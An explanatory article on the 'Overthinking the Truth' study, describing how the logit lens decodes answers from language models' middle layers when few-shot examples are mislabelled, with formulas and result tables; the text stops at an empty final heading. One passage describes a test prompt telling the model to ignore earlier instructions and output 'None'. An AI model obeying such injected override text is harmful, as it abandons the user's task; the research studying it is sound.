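# Decoding Correct Answers from a Language Model's Middle Layers When Its Examples Are Mislabelled

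## Wrong examples in a prompt and how a model builds its answer

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. People often give one a new task by putting a few solved examples in its prompt (the text it receives) and letting it continue the pattern. When the solutions are wrong, the model's answers tend to go wrong too. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) asked where inside the model this happens. They decoded a provisional answer after each layer and found that its accuracy was about the same with right and wrong examples in the early layers but very different in later ones. Their study, a poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, covers eleven models from 2019 to 2023, the largest with 20 billion parameters. They were concerned that an inexperienced programmer who prompts a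 code model with vulnerable code is more likely to get vulnerable code back.

### Classification from a handful of examples

The older way to make a language model sort film reviews into positive and negative was to train it on thousands of labelled reviews, which adjusted its weights, the numbers it had learned. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, could do many tasks without this step. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, followed by a new case, and the weights don't change. Zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction, with no examples. The worked examples are called demonstrations, and in a classification task each one pairs an input with a label.

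*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) includes a short sentiment prompt. The left column below shows the full prompt with its original labels, and the right column shows it with the two labels swapped.

| | Correct demonstrations | False demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| First example | Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative | Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Positive |
| Second example | Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive | Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Negative |
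| New case | Input: Amazing. Sentiment: | Input: Amazing. Sentiment: |

The prompt ends where a label should come, and the model's answer is whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" it gives the higher probability as the next word. The right answer is "Positive" in both columns, because the swap affects only the demonstrations and the experimenters still score against the true label. Given a task instruction $u$, demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ and a new input $x$, the experimenters compare $p(y \mid u, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x)$ across the possible labels $y$.

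### From the prompt to a probability for the next word

The models in the 2023 study are all transformers, and the argument about their middle layers depends on how a transformer is built. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers (12,288 in the largest GPT-3). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in that model), and each layer adds to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is called the residual stream.

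A layer adds to the stream in two steps. Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $X_{\le i}^{l}$ for the vectors at that position and all earlier ones,

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l}).$$

In the first step, each of the layer's several attention heads, indexed by $h$, computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ up to $i$ by comparing the vectors at $i$ and $j$, and scales the weights so that they sum to one. The head then adds the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$ to position $i$, where $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix specific to that head. Suppose that at the end of the sentiment prompt some head puts most of its weight on the label after "Beautiful film". It will then add a transformed copy of the stream's vector at that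 label to the stream at the end of the prompt, and this copy will depend on whether the label is "Positive" or "Negative".

The second step is the feed-forward block, also known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron). At each position separately, it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes more recent models in the same way, with feed-forward blocks handling each position alone, attention heads drawing on the current and earlier positions, and both adding their output to the stream. A false label in a demonstration can therefore affect the answer to the new case only through attention heads. Feed-forward blocks at the last position can amplify or rework what the heads have brought there, but they have no direct access to the demonstrations.

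After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position, which fixes its scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives a score $s_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p(w) = e^{s_w} / \sum_v e^{s_v}$, and the experimenter reads off the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative".

Because every component only adds to the stream, the final scores are a sum of contributions from the original token vector, each attention head and each feed-forward block, with every contribution multiplied by $W_U$. This sum is exact only if the normalisation's scaling factor, which depends on the whole vector, is held fixed. Addition also keeps the vector's number of dimensions the same from layer to layer, so an experimenter can apply the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream halfway up the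 stack. This technique is known as the logit lens.

### Permuted, random and half-correct labels

Halawi and colleagues used fourteen text classification datasets, among them film and financial sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase detection and news topics, and they falsified the demonstrations in different ways. In their main setting, permuted labels, one fixed swap of the classes determines every wrong label in a prompt, so the labels follow a consistent but false rule. In the news dataset AG News, whose labels are World, Sports, Business and Science, a cyclic permutation might turn World into Sports, Sports into Business, Business into Science and Science into World. Every sports article among the demonstrations would then carry the label "Business". With two classes, the only possible permutation is the plain swap in the table above. They defend the setting as realistic because people also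 make systematic errors, such as an inexperienced coder who uses the same wrong method name throughout.

With random labels, each demonstration gets a label drawn at random from the list, so the prompt contains no rule, and some of its labels are right by chance. With half-correct labels, half of the demonstrations have their true label and half have the permuted one, so the prompt supports two incompatible rules equally well.

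For every model and dataset, the authors drew 1,000 prompts, each with fresh demonstrations and a fresh permutation. They varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 40, or from 0 to 20 for GPT2-XL, which has a smaller context window.

### How much accuracy the wrong labels cost

Checking which label has the higher probability would have been a poor way to score these prompts, because of biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. The model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt or appear near its end, and words that were common in its training text. Given the two correct examples above and the meaningless input "N/A", it gave "Positive" a probability of 62%. For another sentiment prompt, the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives, while a cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. Reordering the same few examples could raise a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from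 54% to 93%.

Calibrated accuracy, the measure in the 2023 study, is meant to correct for this kind of bias toward one label. For a two-label task, it is the share of inputs whose true label gets a higher probability than the median probability of that label over the dataset. For a task with $c$ labels, the $\frac{c-1}{c}$ quantile replaces the median, so that guessing scores $1/c$. The correction uses the model's probabilities on the whole dataset, which a person typing in a single prompt does not have. The score therefore reflects how well the model separates the classes and can differ from how often a user would see the right word.

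The accuracy gap is calibrated accuracy with correct demonstrations minus calibrated accuracy with false ones. For GPT-J, an openly available 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, Halawi and colleagues found that the gap widens with the number of demonstrations on most datasets. At 40 demonstrations, it averages 0.28 for permuted labels, 0.15 for random labels and 0.12 for half-correct labels. The last two are close, as expected, because random labels in a two-label task are right half the time. With 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the labels wrong, results moved smoothly between the all-correct and all-wrong cases.

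The 0.28 is the difference between GPT-J's average accuracy with correct demonstrations (65.5%) and with permuted ones (37.4%). This is the largest drop among the three models with reported averages. GPT2-XL falls from 54.2% to 42.0%, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, falls from 61.7% to 45.2%.

An accuracy of 37.4% is almost exactly what guessing would produce, since the fourteen datasets have between two and fourteen labels and their chance levels average about 37%. The contradictory prompt could be making GPT-J answer at random, or GPT-J could be following the false rule on some inputs and the true one on others. The wrong labels it prefers can distinguish these explanations, but only on the nine datasets with more than two labels, because with two labels every error is the permuted label. On those nine, the permuted score measures how often the model prefers the permuted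 label to all the others. Divided by the rate that guessing would produce, this score climbs steadily and reaches twice its initial value at 40 demonstrations. Random guessing would have spread the errors evenly, so GPT-J is copying the false rule. How often it does so depends on the task. A doubling from chance means two answers in three on a three-label dataset, but only one in seven on the encyclopedia dataset DBpedia, which has fourteen labels.

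Other work on model outputs finds the same direction of effect but a considerably different size. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested twelve models and found that replacing the true labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points in nearly all of them. They interpret this to mean that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. The exception was GPT-J, which lost nearly 10% on classification tasks when every label was wrong, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues cite this study as support, and it does support the direction of the effect. The sizes are hard to compare because Min and colleagues used 16 demonstrations, no calibration and, for these classification tasks, a reversed scoring method that measures how probable the input is given each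 label.

Part of the disagreement comes down to which model one tests. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped all the labels in two-class tasks for five families of models. Small models carried on much as before. The GPT-3 models sank as far as guessing and no further, while text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model whose size is not public, fell far below it, which means that it mostly adopted the flipped rule. Training a model to follow instructions made it more resistant: Google's PaLM went down to 31%, and its instruction-trained version Flan-PaLM never dropped below chance. For newer open models there is a single-author preprint by Krishna Kumar (2025), *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, which compares correct and inverted labels on eight tasks. The averages for one model from each study look like this:

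| Model | Demonstrations per prompt | Datasets | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, all labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (2021) | 40 | 14 | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 32 | 6 | 90.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 8 | 79.3% | 52.8% |

The table doesn't allow a ranking of the models because its rows differ in tasks and scoring, and only the first uses calibrated accuracy. It does show that the effect persists in models newer than GPT-J. On SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, eight inverted examples reduce Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 92.5% to 47.4%, close to chance. On a dataset of paired questions, the same model scores 78.4% with correct labels and 71.6% with inverted ones, but only 40.6% with no examples, so even the mislabelled examples helped there. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that non-transformer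 models such as Mamba also pick up flipped labels from their prompt in tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

For the commercial models of 2025 and 2026, the closest evidence concerns mistakes earlier in a conversation rather than wrong examples in a prompt. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often a model solves each problem with and without two earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, the two success rates were nearly unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.13), so initial confidence gave little protection. The correlations were 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests more stability, though a correlation does not measure how much accuracy a model lost.

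### The conjecture that the model "knows" better

Measuring accuracy at the output doesn't show how the model reaches a wrong answer. The false labels might disrupt its processing of the new input from the first layers, so that the right answer never forms at any layer. Or the model might work out the right answer much as it would without the false examples, then replace it in later layers. Halawi and colleagues started from the second idea. Because models often classify well without demonstrations, they conjectured that a model given mislabelled examples "knows" the right answer but imitates the examples and "says" the wrong one.

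In terms of the residual stream, the conjecture predicts that the vector at the last position favours the true label at some middle layer, and that additions from later layers tip it towards the false one. Experiments can test this prediction. The paper's evidence for it is that the accuracy curves diverge midway through the layers, although a right answer can be decodable from a middle layer without the model knowing it in the ordinary sense.

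The name for this pattern, "overthinking", comes from research on image classifiers. In *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018), Kaya, Hong and Dumitras attached extra outputs to the inner layers of these classifiers and found that some images were classified correctly at an early layer but incorrectly at the last. With false demonstrations, the word likewise means that a model is more accurate at an intermediate layer than at its final one. Most readers in 2026 will know it in a different sense, used in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), of written reasoning that runs on so long that the answers get worse.

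## Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

A language model produces an answer only at its last layer, so measuring its accuracy at an earlier one, such as the sixteenth, requires a way to get an answer from that layer. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate layer's vector as if it were the final one. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020, decoding the vector after each layer of GPT-2 with the model's own output matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit nostalgebraist with finding that the resulting probabilities move more or less steadily towards the final answer from one layer to the next.

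### Putting a middle layer in the last layer's place

Write $x^{l}$ for the residual stream at the last position of the prompt after layer $l$, $F^{l}$ for everything that layer $l$ adds there, and $L$ for the number of layers. Then

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + F^{l}.$$

Applying this rule repeatedly, from layer $l+1$ up to the top, gives the last vector in terms of any earlier one:

$$x^{L} = x^{l} + \sum_{m=l+1}^{L} F^{m}.$$

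The model's scores for the next token, the "logits" of the method's name, come from this last vector:

$$s = \text{Norm}(x^{L})\,W_U = \text{Norm}\Big(x^{l} + \sum_{m=l+1}^{L} F^{m}\Big)\,W_U.$$

The logit lens puts $x^{l}$ where the model has $x^{L}$:

$$s^{l} = \text{Norm}(x^{l})\,W_U.$$

The last two formulas differ only by the sum. The lens at layer $l$ therefore gives the scores that the model would produce if every layer after $l$ added nothing, which is why Halawi and colleagues can describe this as "zeroing out" the later layers. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the top layer the sum is empty, so the lens returns the model's real output, and a curve of accuracy by layer ends at the accuracy of the full model.

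Suppose, for example, that a review is positive but its demonstrations have swapped labels. After sixteen layers, the score of "Positive" is 2 higher than that of "Negative". The remaining layers then add 3 in favour of "Negative", which puts it ahead by 1. Softmax turns a score difference $d$ into odds of $e^{d}$ to 1, so the lens at layer 16 correctly favours "Positive" by about 7.4 to 1, while the full model wrongly favours "Negative" by about 2.7 to 1.

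The example leaves out the normalisation. Its scaling factor at layer 16 differs from the one at the top, so the lens scores are not exactly a running total of the final ones. Some descriptions of the lens also omit the normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, gives the formula as the unembedding matrix times the raw vector, whereas the 2023 study keeps the normalisation.

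The method takes little compute because a single run of the prompt through the model gives the vectors for all layers, and there is nothing to train. Earlier research on stopping a network early had mostly aimed at faster answers, and most of it either changed how the network was trained or trained extra classifiers to decode the inner layers. Halawi and colleagues wanted to observe an existing model. A decoder with no new parameters is better for this because the experimenter can't accidentally train it to produce the answer.

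### Why a half-finished vector can mean anything

Training scores a language model only on its final output, so its intermediate vectors need not be in a form that the unembedding can read. A model could in principle store the sentiment of a review in one format at layer 10 and convert it to another at layer 25. Barez and colleagues point out that the lens assumes intermediate vectors are in the format the output layer uses, though they may be organised very differently.

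Intermediate layers might be readable because each layer only adds to a running total. One can think of that total as a provisional prediction and of each layer as a correction to it, a view Belrose and colleagues call iterative inference. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a twelve-layer model that receives the sequence A B C A B, where the obvious continuation is C. Under the lens, C may be among the twenty most probable tokens at layer 6 and then rise to first place by the final layer. Their survey also describes a less tidy case, in which the probabilities stay flat through the early and middle layers and settle on a token only in the last few. The assumption that intermediate layers are readable fails more often in some model families than in others. For the GPT-Neo models, nostalgebraist reported in 2021 that the plain lens extracts nothing useful.

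Setting the later layers' contribution to zero is also debatable. If the later layers add roughly the same vector for every input, the model can come to rely on that constant offset, but the lens discards it along with everything else those layers do. Belrose and colleagues call the choice of zero "somewhat arbitrary" for this reason, and their tuned lens replaces the zero with a correction learned for each layer.

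The Jacobian lens, a more recent alternative from 2026, makes the assumption easier to see. It multiplies the intermediate vector by a matrix $J_l$ before the normalisation and unembedding. Barez and colleagues define $J_l$ as the average, over many prompts and positions, of the derivative of the final vectors with respect to the vector at layer $l$. It estimates how a small change at layer $l$ would alter the final vectors after passing through the later layers. If the later layers added nothing, a change at layer $l$ would reach the top of the same position unaltered, $J_l$ for that position would be the identity matrix, and the Jacobian lens would reduce to the logit lens. The logit lens therefore ignores how later layers respond to their input.

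### A probe, and why the lens asks for more

The usual alternative is a probe, a separate classifier trained on a layer's vectors. To probe for sentiment at layer 16, an experimenter would run a few thousand labelled reviews through the model, save the layer-16 vector $x^{16}$ for each, and fit a direction $v$ and an offset $b$ so that $x^{16} \cdot v + b$ is above zero for positive reviews and below zero for negative ones.

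The lens has nearly the same form. If $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $w$, the lens prefers "Positive" to "Negative" by

$$s^{l}_{\text{Positive}} - s^{l}_{\text{Negative}} = \text{Norm}(x^{l}) \cdot (u_{\text{Positive}} - u_{\text{Negative}}).$$

Both methods measure how far the vector points along some direction. For a probe, the experimenter searches for the direction that best separates the labelled examples. The lens uses the direction, already in the model's weights, that decides between the two words at the output.

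Halawi and colleagues argue for the lens on the basis of this difference. High probe accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the right answer from the layer, which they consider a low bar when the task is easy and the vectors have many dimensions. With 12,288 numbers in each vector and only 1,000 training reviews, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce any assignment of labels to those reviews, even a random one. High lens accuracy means that the answer lies along a direction that the model later decodes from. It also implies high probe accuracy, because a probe could have learned that same direction. The reverse doesn't hold, since the answer might lie along a direction that the unembedding ignores.

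Control tasks address the first complaint, that the probe does the work itself. In a control task, which Barez and colleagues trace to Hewitt and Liang in 2019, the experimenter trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on sentiment and 90% on random labels owes most of its success to its own capacity, while one that scores 95% and 55% has found information in the vectors. Control tasks can't establish that the model uses this information, and Barez and colleagues note that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

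In one experiment in the 2023 paper, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" for SST-2 film reviews with "A" and "B", again with wrong labels in the demonstrations. Decoding from an earlier layer gave better than chance accuracy with the original words but not with "A" and "B". A probe trained to detect sentiment would presumably have done about equally well in both cases, because the reviews were the same. The lens can only detect sentiment that the model has already connected to the word it will have to output, and wrong demonstrations give the model no way to learn that "A" stands for positive.

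Barez and colleagues deny that the lens shows what the model is using at a middle layer. They consider the method correlational because decoded tokens represent, at most, information that can be recovered from the vector, and nobody has tested what part that information plays in the computation. This is a fair objection to a strong reading of the 2023 argument, since the model decodes only after the final layer, by which point later layers may have cancelled, overwritten or reused whatever was present at layer 16.

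Still, the additive structure makes the lens's evidence slightly more than correlational. Because $x^{L}$ contains $x^{l}$ as one of its terms, any component of $x^{l}$ along the "Positive" minus "Negative" direction adds directly to the final score difference, apart from the change of scale. In the invented example above, the 2 points for "Positive" remain in the final total, but the later layers add 3 points for "Negative". A direction found by a probe has no such guaranteed path to the output. The formula doesn't show how the later layers respond to the 2 points. They might use them as input and produce the opposite, or they might derive "Negative" from the demonstrations without using them. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment that changes the vector and runs the rest of the model.

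The lens also has a practical advantage for studying mislabelled demonstrations. A probe could extract the true sentiment from every layer up to the last, even while the model outputs the wrong label, so its accuracy might never decline. The lens's final reading is the model's output, so if the output is wrong and an earlier reading was right, the lens's accuracy must fall somewhere between them.

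### Turning label probabilities into an accuracy

The lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2, but the experimenter needs only the few that serve as labels. The simplest score, raw accuracy, is the share of inputs for which the true label has a higher probability than any other label.

Raw accuracy suffers from the label bias that Zhao and colleagues described. Halawi and colleagues saw this bias on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset with the labels "True" and "False". On thirty random test inputs, the model tended to give "True" the higher probability whether or not the two sentences were paraphrases. Raw accuracy is then close to 50% however well the model distinguishes the two groups.

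Zhao and colleagues correct the bias by putting a meaningless input such as "N/A" after the demonstrations and recording the probability $q$ that the model gives each label. They then divide each label's probability on a real input by its $q$ and choose the label with the largest quotient. In their experiments, $q$ is an average over "N/A", the token "[MASK]" and an empty string. When there are two labels whose probabilities sum to one, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of "Positive" on the real and meaningless inputs, "Positive" wins when $p/q > (1-p)/(1-q)$, which simplifies to $p > q$. If $q$ is 0.62, a review must get more than 0.62 to count as positive. The method needs no other data, so someone with a single prompt could use it.

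The 2023 study cites this work for its calibrated accuracy, but for two labels it sets the threshold at the median over the whole dataset. Zhao and colleagues chose the word "calibration" by analogy with zeroing a scale before use. Neither procedure has much to do with calibration in the statistical sense, where events forecast with 70% probability should happen 70% of the time.

We can apply the median rule to six invented reviews, three positive and three negative, assuming the two label probabilities sum to one. The median probability of "Positive" is 0.675, halfway between 0.65 and 0.70, and the median probability of "Negative" is 0.325.

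| True class | Probability of "Positive" | Probability of "Negative" | Raw answer | True label against its median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.90 | 0.10 | Positive, right | 0.90 > 0.675, right |
| Positive | 0.80 | 0.20 | Positive, right | 0.80 > 0.675, right |
| Positive | 0.70 | 0.30 | Positive, right | 0.70 > 0.675, right |
| Negative | 0.65 | 0.35 | Positive, wrong | 0.35 > 0.325, right |
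| Negative | 0.60 | 0.40 | Positive, wrong | 0.40 > 0.325, right |
| Negative | 0.55 | 0.45 | Positive, wrong | 0.45 > 0.325, right |

Raw accuracy is 50%, because "Positive" always has the higher probability. Calibrated accuracy is 100%, because every positive review gets a higher probability for "Positive" than every negative one. With the "N/A" method's threshold of 0.62, five of the six answers would be right, because the negative review at 0.65 would still be labelled positive.

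The median works as a threshold for a balanced dataset because it assigns each label to half of the inputs. Halawi and colleagues assume balance and try to ensure it by sampling the labels with equal probability. If four of the six reviews were positive, a median threshold would label only three as positive, so even a model that ranked all six perfectly would score 83%.

With $c$ labels, each label is correct for $1/c$ of the inputs, so the threshold is the $\frac{c-1}{c}$ quantile instead of the median. On AG News, a news dataset with four labels, an article about sports counts as correct if its probability for "Sports" is in the top quarter of the "Sports" probabilities across all articles. The rule judges each label separately, so an article could be in the top quarter for both "Sports" and "World", or for no label at all. With more than two labels, calibrated accuracy therefore doesn't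 measure how often a procedure that picks one answer per input would be right, although a perfect ranking still yields 100%.

### What a high calibrated accuracy at a middle layer means

Calibrated accuracy depends only on how a label's probabilities rank the inputs. If a later layer subtracted 0.73 from the score difference between "Positive" and "Negative" for every review in the table, the probability of "Positive" would fall below 0.5 for the three negative reviews and stay above 0.5 for the positive ones. Raw accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%. Calibrated accuracy would not change, and the layer would have added no information about which reviews are positive.

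This insensitivity is useful for comparing layers. A constant preference for one label word can appear or disappear from one layer to the next, and each change would look like a gain or loss of skill in raw accuracy. The median rule also reduces the problem of setting later layers to zero. If the lens leaves out mostly a constant offset, the omission mainly shifts all the score differences in a two-label task by about the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But an omitted contribution that varies with the input can reorder the reviews, and no choice of threshold can correct that.

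However, a calibrated accuracy of 100% at layer 16 doesn't show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. If every probability in the table were divided by 1,000, "Positive" would get between 0.00055 and 0.00090, the two labels together would hold 0.1% of the total, and nearly all the rest would go to tokens unrelated to film reviews. The ranking and the calibrated accuracy would stay the same, but a user who stopped the model at this layer would see an unrelated word every time.

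The possibility matters more at middle layers than at the output. After forty demonstrations, the full model has had ample evidence that a label should come next, but an early layer may not yet have narrowed the vocabulary down to the labels. In an appendix, Halawi and colleagues therefore also report raw accuracy, which they found much noisier at early layers; top-1 accuracy, which requires the true label to be the most probable token in the entire vocabulary; and the total probability of the label words. In those plots, the gap between correct and false demonstrations emerges on the other measures as this total probability rises.

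Calibrated accuracy also distinguishes label probabilities that carry no information about sentiment from those that rank the reviews the wrong way round. If the table were reversed, so that the negative reviews got 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 for "Positive" and the positive ones got 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, raw accuracy would still be 50%. Calibrated accuracy would fall to 0%, because every negative review would rank above every positive one. A layer whose label probabilities carried no information about sentiment would score about 50% on both measures. So when a calibrated curve for a two-label task falls below chance in the later layers, the model still distinguishes positive from negative reviews there but attaches the wrong words to them.

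## The main finding: accuracy with right and wrong examples parts midway

Halawi and colleagues plotted accuracy against layer depth for eleven models, using the answer decoded at each layer and a score that discounts label bias. Eight of the models had been trained only to continue text: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama2-7B and four models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The remaining three were versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX that other developers had trained further to follow instructions.

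Of the fourteen real datasets, three cover sentiment (in film reviews, poems and financial news) and four cover hate speech or the attitude a tweet expresses. Two test whether a pair of texts means the same thing, two test whether a statement follows from a passage, and three require the model to identify a topic or type. In an example from one of the inference tasks, a passage reports that drugs such as aspirin can cause bleeding in the gut, and the model has to label the statement that aspirin prevents it "True" or "False". There are also two toy datasets. In Unnatural, the model names the category of an object, such as "plant/vegetable" for "onions" or "sport" for "hockey". The other is the SST-2 film-review set with "A" and "B" as labels. The averages below cover the fourteen real datasets, while counts of datasets cover all sixteen.

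Each curve shows the scores of every layer's label probabilities over a dataset's 1,000 prompts. The authors drew one curve each for correct, permuted, random and half-correct labels, and one for prompts with no demonstrations.

### GPT-J layer by layer

GPT-J has 28 layers. With correct demonstrations, its accuracy tends to rise with depth. With permuted labels, it rises in much the same way for about a dozen layers. The two curves separate between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy keeps improving with correct demonstrations but falls with permuted labels, reaching 37.4% at the last layer, about the level of guessing.

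Halawi and colleagues measured the decline by comparing GPT-J's last layer with layer 16, twelve layers earlier. With permuted labels, decoding at layer 16 gives an average accuracy of 47.7%, 10.3 points better than the full model. With correct demonstrations, the full model is 1.5 points better (65.5% against 64.0%).

Layer 16 is slightly above the point where the curves separate. The accuracy gap there is already 16.3 points, 58% of its final 28.1. Stopping GPT-J at this layer therefore avoids less than half of the damage from the false labels.

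The decline doesn't depend on using calibrated accuracy. When the authors scored GPT-J by raw accuracy, early layers performed at chance on some datasets, but an intermediate layer still beat the last one on a majority of them.

The curve for prompts without examples matters because a user who distrusts the examples could delete them. Early exit is only attractive if it does better than deletion, and the 2023 paper's table of averages has no zero-shot column for that comparison. Results from a newer model give some idea of how well deletion works. Krishna Kumar found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% with no examples, 16.7 points more than with eight inverted ones. Deleting the inverted examples would thus regain 63% of the accuracy lost by using them instead of correct ones. These figures are ordinary accuracy on eight datasets and exclude outputs that matched no label (12.9% of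 the zero-shot outputs on AG News), so they can't be compared directly with GPT-J's.

Halawi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of another kind of misleading prompt, inserting an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and output "None". On eight tasks, decoding GPT-NeoX at layer 20 gave better results than decoding at the last layer, and sometimes better results than a zero-shot prompt.

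### How much an early exit regains

The paper gives exact averages for three models. "Exit" in the table means decoding at the exit layer, which is equivalent to removing all later layers.

| Model | Exit layer | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, exit | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.42% | 47.72% | 65.54% | 64.00% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 | 41.97% | 44.63% | 54.19% | 53.68% |
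| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.19% | 46.06% | 61.68% | 62.15% |

Early exit shrinks the accuracy gap for GPT-J from 28.12 to 16.28 points, a 42% reduction. The reduction is 26% for GPT2-XL and 2% for GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J, 1.54 of the 11.84 points closed come from a fall in accuracy with correct demonstrations. The improvement with false demonstrations alone equals 37% of the original gap for GPT-J, 22% for GPT2-XL and 5% for GPT-NeoX. The GPT-NeoX figure is higher than its 2% reduction because its accuracy with correct demonstrations also rises.

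The paper reports a standard error of about 1.5 points for each average. GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points with false demonstrations is smaller than that, so the table provides no good evidence that stopping this model at layer 32 helps. GPT2-XL's gain of 2.7 points is larger, but still less than twice the standard error.

The quoted errors may be too cautious. If a model answers $n = 1{,}000$ inputs and gets a proportion $p = 0.45$ right, the standard error of its accuracy is

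$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points. This is close to the quoted figure, which therefore looks like the typical error for one dataset. An average over fourteen datasets with independent errors would have a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. On that reading, GPT2-XL's improvement is very unlikely to be a sampling accident, and GPT-NeoX's remains doubtful.

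GPT-J, which the authors use for most of their illustrations, gains by far the most of the three models from an early exit, mainly because its final accuracy is so low. Its middle layers are not much more accurate than those of the other two models. With permuted labels, the early-exit accuracies of all three fall between 44.6% and 47.7%.

### The other models, and other wordings of the prompt

For each of the eleven models, Halawi and colleagues also counted the datasets on which one chosen exit layer did better than the full model when the demonstrations were false.

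| Model | Exit layer | Datasets on which the exit layer did better, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX | 27 | 14 |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 16 | 11 |
| Llama2-7B | 19 | 16 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 | 13 |
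| GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned | 32 | 11 |

The exit layer does better than the last layer in every model, which is good evidence that overthinking is not limited to GPT-J. The evidence is weaker for some individual models. In four of them, the exit layer wins on exactly 11 of 16 datasets, and it would win on at least that many about 10% of the time if the two layers were equally likely to win on each dataset. For GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, these counts also use different exit layers from the table of averages (36 and 27 instead of 30 and 32). Accuracy fluctuates from layer to layer, so a researcher who chooses among dozens of layers after seeing the curves will usually find one that beats the last layer by luck. Choosing the layer on half of the datasets and counting wins on the other half would remove this bias.

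Llama2-7B is the most persuasive case after GPT-J. Halawi and colleagues report that its developers, unlike those of the other models, used published scaling laws to decide how much text a model of its size should learn from. Since Llama2-7B does better at layer 19 than at the last layer on every dataset, Halawi and colleagues conclude that undertraining doesn't explain the effect. They also found that the effect didn't clearly depend on model size or instruction tuning.

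Size may still affect how readily a model follows false demonstrations. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family do better with ordinary examples and are more likely to choose the answer that misleading examples suggest. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the neurons that most strongly favoured the misleading answer were concentrated in layers 33 to 35. This is consistent with false examples having their effect in late layers, but the researchers searched only layers 24 to 35, so they could not have found such neurons in the first two thirds of the model.

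The wording of the prompt also matters. For the SST-2 film reviews, Halawi and colleagues tried fifteen formats from Zhao and colleagues' work. With false demonstrations, accuracy rose and then fell in ten of them. Four others lacked this pattern, and the remaining one gave poor results even with correct demonstrations. The ten formats use "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels, while the four use "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or a rating of 0 or 5. A film review makes the word "good" or "bad" likely with or without examples, but it does little to favour "Yes" over "No" until the model has connected that word to the question. This suggests that accuracy through the lens rises mainly when the label words have an obvious link to the input. However, the evidence is only fifteen formats on one dataset. GPT-J was also tested on other datasets with "True" and "False" as labels,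 such as the paraphrase set MRPC.

### Whether the middle layers "recover" the right answers

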